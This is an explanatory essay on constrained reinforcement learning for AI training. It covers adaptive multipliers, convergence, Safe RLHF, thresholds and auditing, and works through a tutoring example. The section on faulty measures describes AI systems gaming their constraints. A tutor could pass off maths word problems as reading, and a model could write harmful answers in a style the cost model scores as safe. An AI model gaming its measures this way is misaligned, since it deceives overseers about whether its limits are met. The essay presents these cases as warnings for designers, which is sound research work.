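Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the multiplier keeps updating and the system always uses the best policy for its current value, the long-run average satisfies the constraint with probability 1. The average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best value the constraint permits, where B is the largest possible gap between the constrained reward and its threshold in one step. In the tutoring example B is 0.6, so the loss is at most 0.09 points a session. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds the threshold by some margin, as the all-reading policy does here.

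This guarantee covers the whole sequence of sessions, so it doesn't apply to a policy taken from one moment in training. Designers can keep the guarantee by continuing to update the multiplier after deployment. They train a policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and ordinary software counts the reading sessions and updates the multiplier, which records how far reading has fallen behind. In a test where an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs met all four requirements.

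More frequent updates make the mixture finer. If the tutoring system updated its bonus after every session, the cycle in the table would take five sessions instead of five weeks. A chat assistant would need one multiplier shared by all its conversations, because the overall share can't be measured from a single conversation.

The other way is to save the policies from training and draw one at random for each run. The tutoring system needs only two, one that teaches only maths, drawn with probability 0.6, and one that teaches only reading, drawn with probability 0.4. A large network might need thousands of saved versions, which is impractical. Averaging their parameters doesn't help, because the resulting network doesn't behave like a random choice between them.

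### Making the last policy settle

Developers normally deploy the final policy, so they need a training method whose final policy is good. The usual method can fail badly at this. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) used it to train a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The results looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the figure alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but achieved nothing.

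A simple game shows why this happens. One player changes x to make the product xy smaller, and the other changes y to make it larger. The game balances when x and y are both zero. If both players follow the current gradient with a step size of 0.1, each step takes them about 0.5% further from that point, and after 100 steps they are 64% further away. An optimistic update doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one, which accounts for the other player's next move and turns their path towards the balance point. Moskovitz and colleagues show that both players have to use this update, so changing only the multiplier's update isn't enough.

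With optimistic updates, the figure learned a kneeling walk that stayed below the limit. The method also did better than training with a fixed multiplier set to its estimated best value. However, the convergence proof doesn't cover neural network policies.

Moskovitz and colleagues also found that an existing benchmark used extreme thresholds, which avoid the swings. If a school required 100% reading, for example, a large fixed bonus would be enough. A method can therefore do well on such a benchmark and still fail on a limit like 40%.

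Stopping the swings doesn't guarantee a good policy. In experiments from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method's last policy violated the constraint. A method that adjusts the multiplier through feedback control removed the swings but settled on a policy far from the best one. A method with optimistic updates and another with added regularisation both came close to the best permitted policy.

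The relative speed of the two updates matters too. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with one state, two actions and a 50% threshold. The policy converged when the multiplier changed faster than the policy, but kept swinging between its extremes when the policy changed faster. Szepesvári notes that nearly all papers using two speeds update the policy faster.

A KL penalty can also make the policy settle. In the tutoring example with β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the best reading share changes smoothly with the bonus. The update rule, still with η = 0.5, then settles at a bonus of about 0.96 and a reading share of 40%. Because the multiplier adjusts during training, designers don't have to recalculate the bonus whenever β or the average gain from maths changes.

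But training a language model usually alternates small updates to the network and the multiplier, and never reaches the best policy for any one multiplier. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that this procedure has no convergence guarantee for the last model, even with a KL penalty. They prove that optimistic updates converge when training can set every response's probability directly. For a real network, they prove only that the last model ends up near the best one, with a gap that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

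### Goals about how often things happen

A threshold is one kind of goal about frequencies. Zahavy and colleagues study a wider class, in which designers minimise a convex function of how often the system takes each action in each state. A convex function has a single valley, and its value at a mixture of two sets of frequencies is never higher than the same weighted average of their values. The class includes matching a target distribution, copying how often an expert takes each action in each state, and visiting all states as evenly as possible.

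Such a function lets designers make a large shortfall count more than a small one. Suppose the school maximises the average gain minus 5 times the squared reading shortfall. With a maths share of p above 0.6, the total is

2 + p − 5(p − 0.6)²,

which is highest at p = 0.7. The school then gets 30% reading, because this penalty is too weak to hold 40%. Multiplying the shortfall penalty by ten instead gives 39%. The exchange rate grows as reading falls further below the target, whereas in a weighted sum it stays the same.

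Training becomes a game between a policy and a second algorithm that sets the reward. After each round, the second algorithm uses the average frequencies so far to reward whatever would advance the goal fastest. An ordinary reinforcement learning method then trains the policy on the new reward.

Suppose the only goal is a split of 60% maths and 40% reading, and the designers measure the error as half the sum of the squared differences between the target and actual shares. The reward for each subject is then its target share minus its share so far. After one week of maths, the reward is 0.4 for reading and −0.4 for maths, so the system switches to reading. Each subject's share is now 50%, so the reward for reading falls to −0.1 and the system switches back to maths. After five weeks, it has spent three on maths and two on reading.

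Zahavy and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average of the policies, as with the adaptive multiplier. If both algorithms learn well enough, this average approaches the best solution, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many rounds.

Kulkarni and colleagues reward a model for spreading its maths solutions across five languages. Their reward has the same form, a target share minus an observed share, but they measure the observed share in the current group of responses instead of averaging it over training. Their reward therefore acts on the model that developers will deploy. However, the estimate is noisy because one group contains only a few responses.

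### Setting a share in a model's text

The same approach can control the proportions in a language model's writing. Suppose 10% of the biographies a model writes are about women, and its developers want 50%. The odds have to rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so each biography of a woman must become nine times as likely relative to the others. By the KL formula, this takes a bonus of β × ln 9, which is about 0.22 when β = 0.1.

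This is also the smallest change that reaches the target, measured by KL divergence from the starting model. The relative probabilities of texts stay the same among the biographies of women and among the rest. The developers don't need to know the starting share, because an adaptive multiplier can find the bonus by counting how many of the model's biographies are about women. They need a reliable way to tell whom a biography is about. A real network may only get close to the target.

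A rule that every biography must follow, such as giving a date of birth, needs different treatment. The ideal model gives zero probability to any text that breaks the rule and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Checking each text and discarding those that fail achieves this, but adding a finite bonus to the reward doesn't. Discarding texts by a fixed rule would be wrong if the target were for 50% of biographies to be about women, because a biography of a man isn't a mistake.

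### Separate models for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses an adaptive multiplier to balance helpfulness and harm, which annotators judged separately. They marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, so the annotators never have to settle the trade-off.

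The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Rankings alone don't set a zero point, so the cost model also trains on the safe and unsafe labels, which push scores for safe responses below zero and scores for unsafe ones above it. A cost limit of zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, which people can check.

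Dai and colleagues first aim for a cost of at most zero for every response. Because that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limit the average cost instead, and they can make this limit stricter by adding a constant. The multiplier rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Researchers applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, collecting new human judgements each time. From the second round, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. By human labels, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model gained 245 Elo points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness. On the usual scale, this means the final model would beat the original about 80% of the time on helpfulness and 82% on harmlessness.

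These gains come from the whole procedure, including three rounds of new data, not just from the multiplier. Dai and colleagues also found that the adaptive multiplier handled the conflict between the two objectives better than fixed weights did.

### Stopping before a reward model fails

In constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, the limit is the point beyond which a proxy reward stops being useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes its own version of the method. The researchers first trained models to maximise a reward model's score without a KL penalty, and compared the rising reward with scores from a more trusted "gold" model. The proxy point is the reward at which the gold score peaks. They repeated this several times and kept the most conservative value, then trained a new model to reach that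 reward while staying close to the starting model.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-ranking example, setting targets of 5 each for revenue and engagement would stop training at the peak of the true total, even though the proxy leaves out diversity and well-being. But finding that peak requires a trusted measure and extra training runs, and the peak can move when the starting model changes.

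The original version combined several rule-based rewards, while the 2025 version has only one learned reward. With several rewards, each needs its own threshold for where it stops being useful, and that threshold may depend on the levels of the others.

### What later methods changed

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. It estimates the average cost with a moving average and divides the combined training signal by 1 plus the multiplier, so a large multiplier doesn't produce very large updates.

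*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the cost exceeds its limit. This can work where fixed multipliers fail because the penalty is one-sided and applies to an average, so it isn't a fixed reward for each output. Suppose the tutoring system loses 2 points for each unit by which its overall reading share falls below 0.4. All maths then scores 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, all reading scores 2, and a 60/40 split of maths and reading scores 2.6, the highest possible. Any penalty above 1 would have the same optimum. The training code has to apply the penalty to the average over many sessions, because applying it to each session separately would amount to a fixed reward for reading.

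*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several other successors. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the limit. This is stricter than requiring the estimated average cost to meet it, since an estimate from a small sample can be too low by chance. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of their average, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, doesn't change the model's weights and sets the balance between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

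In the thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) notes that multiplier methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly. Agnihotri proposes MOPO, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, and reports that it works on language models with billions of parameters.

### Strict priorities with some tolerance

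Designers can train for a strict priority in stages. They first maximise the most important attribute, then maximise the next one without giving up any of the first. They need a tolerance, because exact ties are rare and every estimate has error. If the lowest accident risk they reach in the first stage is 1.0%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points allows them to choose the most useful policy with a risk of at most 1.1%. The second stage is then a constrained problem, but its threshold comes from the first stage instead of a guess about what is achievable.

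A larger tolerance makes the priority less strict. If the tolerance is smaller than the error in the risk estimates, which policies qualify for the second stage depends on chance.

A related approach gives one attribute priority only up to a threshold. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert compared this with a more flexible rule that penalises losses on any attribute much more heavily than it rewards gains. On a toy problem about carrying breakable bottles, their agent solved the problem faster than one that used a threshold.

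The function 1 − e⁻ˣ has this shape. It turns a gain of 2 into 0.86 and a loss of 2 into −6.4. No gain on one other attribute can make up for that loss, because the value of a gain never exceeds 1. But this caution depends on the units. If designers measured the same attribute in hundreds of points, the gain and the loss would be worth 0.0198 and −0.0202, and the caution would almost disappear. Smith and colleagues call this the calibration problem and list it as unsolved. They also warn that a very cautious agent with many objectives might never act at all.

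### Choosing the trade-off after training

Designers who can't agree on a trade-off beforehand can train several policies and let people compare the results. People can then choose between, say, 2.6 points at 40% reading and 2.5 points at 50%, instead of choosing abstract weights.

The number of policies grows quickly with the number of attributes. If weights move in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two attributes, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. A single network that takes the weights or multipliers as an input, as in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, avoids training each policy separately, but it still has to work well for every setting someone might choose.

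Training with every weighting doesn't produce every useful policy, since no weighting singles out the 60/40 split in the tutoring example. The school can still get that split by using the reading policy in a random 40% of sessions. If it assigned each pupil one policy instead, the overall split would be the same, but most pupils would never read in their sessions.

In a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues, a reader argues that combining objectives with a fixed formula is just ordinary training on a more complicated reward. But the reader sees advantages in keeping the values separate, because people can then inspect them and change the formula while the system is running. Designers lose both advantages if they combine the values before training and keep only the total.

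### Where the thresholds come from

A threshold can be as much of a guess as a weight. The school may have picked 40% because it is a round number. Satija, Pineau and colleagues regard the need to know thresholds in advance as the main limitation of constrained training (*Multi-Objective SPIBB*, 2021).

With a threshold, the school can at least see how much gain it gives up. In the tutoring example, the best permitted gain is 3 minus the required reading share, so raising the minimum from 40% to 41% lowers that gain by 0.01 points a session. The optimal multiplier of 1 is the gain lost per whole unit of reading share. If the school finds this loss too large, it can lower the minimum, which is an easier decision than choosing a bonus whose effect nobody can predict.

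Satija and colleagues instead take their limits from an existing policy. The new policy must do at least as well as the old one on every objective, up to a small allowed error and with a chosen level of confidence. Within those limits, users can set any weights, and a badly chosen weight can't make any objective much worse. They applied this to sepsis treatment records, since testing new policies on patients would be dangerous. Limiting only the user's weighted sum doesn't give the same protection, because one objective can get worse while the sum improves.

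The protection is only as good as the old policy. If a school spends 10% of its time on reading, a new system that also spends 10% would pass. If the school already splits its time exactly 60/40, the system can't improve on it, because any gain in test scores takes time from reading. The method helps most when the old policy is wasteful and both attributes can improve together.

### Limits that rest on faulty measures

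Each constraint also needs a measure, and training can exploit that measure as it can a reward. Suppose software counts a session as reading whenever it begins with a paragraph of text. The tutoring system could then meet the 40% minimum with maths word problems. The multiplier would make this worse, since it rises until the measured share reaches 40%, whether or not the pupils are practising reading.

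The warning from Wang and colleagues about strong optimisation against a faulty proxy also applies to cost models. Under Safe RLHF, a model might learn to write harmful answers in a style that the cost model scores as safe. A constraint reduces the optimisation pressure in one respect, because the model gains nothing by pushing the measured cost far below the limit, whereas a weighted sum keeps rewarding lower cost. But the pressure to reach the limit can be strong, particularly if the limit is hard to meet with answers that are actually safe.

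Constrained training can also fail because the multiplier is still a weight in a sum at any given moment, and under GRPO an easy reward can dominate regardless of its weight. This may partly explain why two models collapsed under a constrained method in the maths tests by Li, Woo and colleagues.

### Averages and single cases

A limit on average cost still allows bad individual outcomes. Suppose safe responses have a cost of −2 and seriously harmful ones a cost of 10. A model that gives one seriously harmful response for every five safe ones has an average cost of zero, so it would satisfy a limit of zero. If the cost were 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, the limit would apply to the rate of harm, which is easier to interpret. Even then, a limit of 1% would allow 10,000 harmful responses in every million.

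The same problem affects systems that act over time. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on the total cost of a run doesn't guarantee safety at each moment in it. Limiting the cost in each state requires a separate multiplier for each one, and a continuous range of states would need infinitely many. A single multiplier would apply the same penalty everywhere, including where it is far too weak. The paper's solution is a network that supplies the multipliers.

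Stricter limits reduce the average gain more. With the ten pupils whose advantage in maths ranges from 0.1 to 1.9 points, a 40% minimum for reading across the whole group lowers the average gain by 0.16 points a session, because the system can give all the reading sessions to the four pupils who lose least. If the minimum applies to each pupil, the loss is 0.4 points. The school may well accept the larger loss, since under the group rule six pupils never read. But designers who know only that the school wants "40% reading" can't tell which rule it meant.

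### What designers should write down

Someone who reads only the training code can't recover the intended trade-off. A bonus of 1 for reading might come from a school that wants 40% reading, or from one that doesn't care about the split. Published descriptions are often incomplete too, as Knox and colleagues found with driving systems. A short record of the intended trade-off, written before training, would let an auditor compare it with the result. The table gives two invented examples.

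| Item | Tutoring system | Assistant for questions about medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Test score, reading | Accuracy, brevity, dangerous doses, needless refusals |
| How to measure them | Weekly test; a teacher labels a sample of sessions by subject | A pharmacist reviews a sample; software counts words |
| Limits | At least 40% reading | No dose above the approved maximum; at most 5% needless refusals |
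| Where each limit applies | Across each pupil's sessions in a term | Doses: every answer. Refusals: across all answers |
| Exchange rate within the limits | None; maximise the test score | 100 fewer words never justify a factual error |
| What the designers deploy | A policy with a running count for each pupil | The final model, with a separate check on doses |

Each kind of entry needs a different test. One dangerous dose proves that a limit on every output was violated, but a clean sample doesn't rule out violations elsewhere. A limit across outputs can't be checked from a single answer, so the auditor has to count over a large enough sample. If the limit applies to each pupil, the auditor needs the complete record of every pupil's term.

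An auditor can test whether the reward matches the exchange rate the designers recorded. If they agreed that 100 extra words are as bad as one minor omission, an answer with one minor omission should score about the same as an otherwise equal answer that avoids the omission but is 100 words longer. If one scores far higher, the reward's exchange rate differs from the agreed one.

The record should also give the reason for each threshold and name the person who can change it. If designers write the record only after seeing the trained model, they can present whatever trade-off the model learned as the one they intended.
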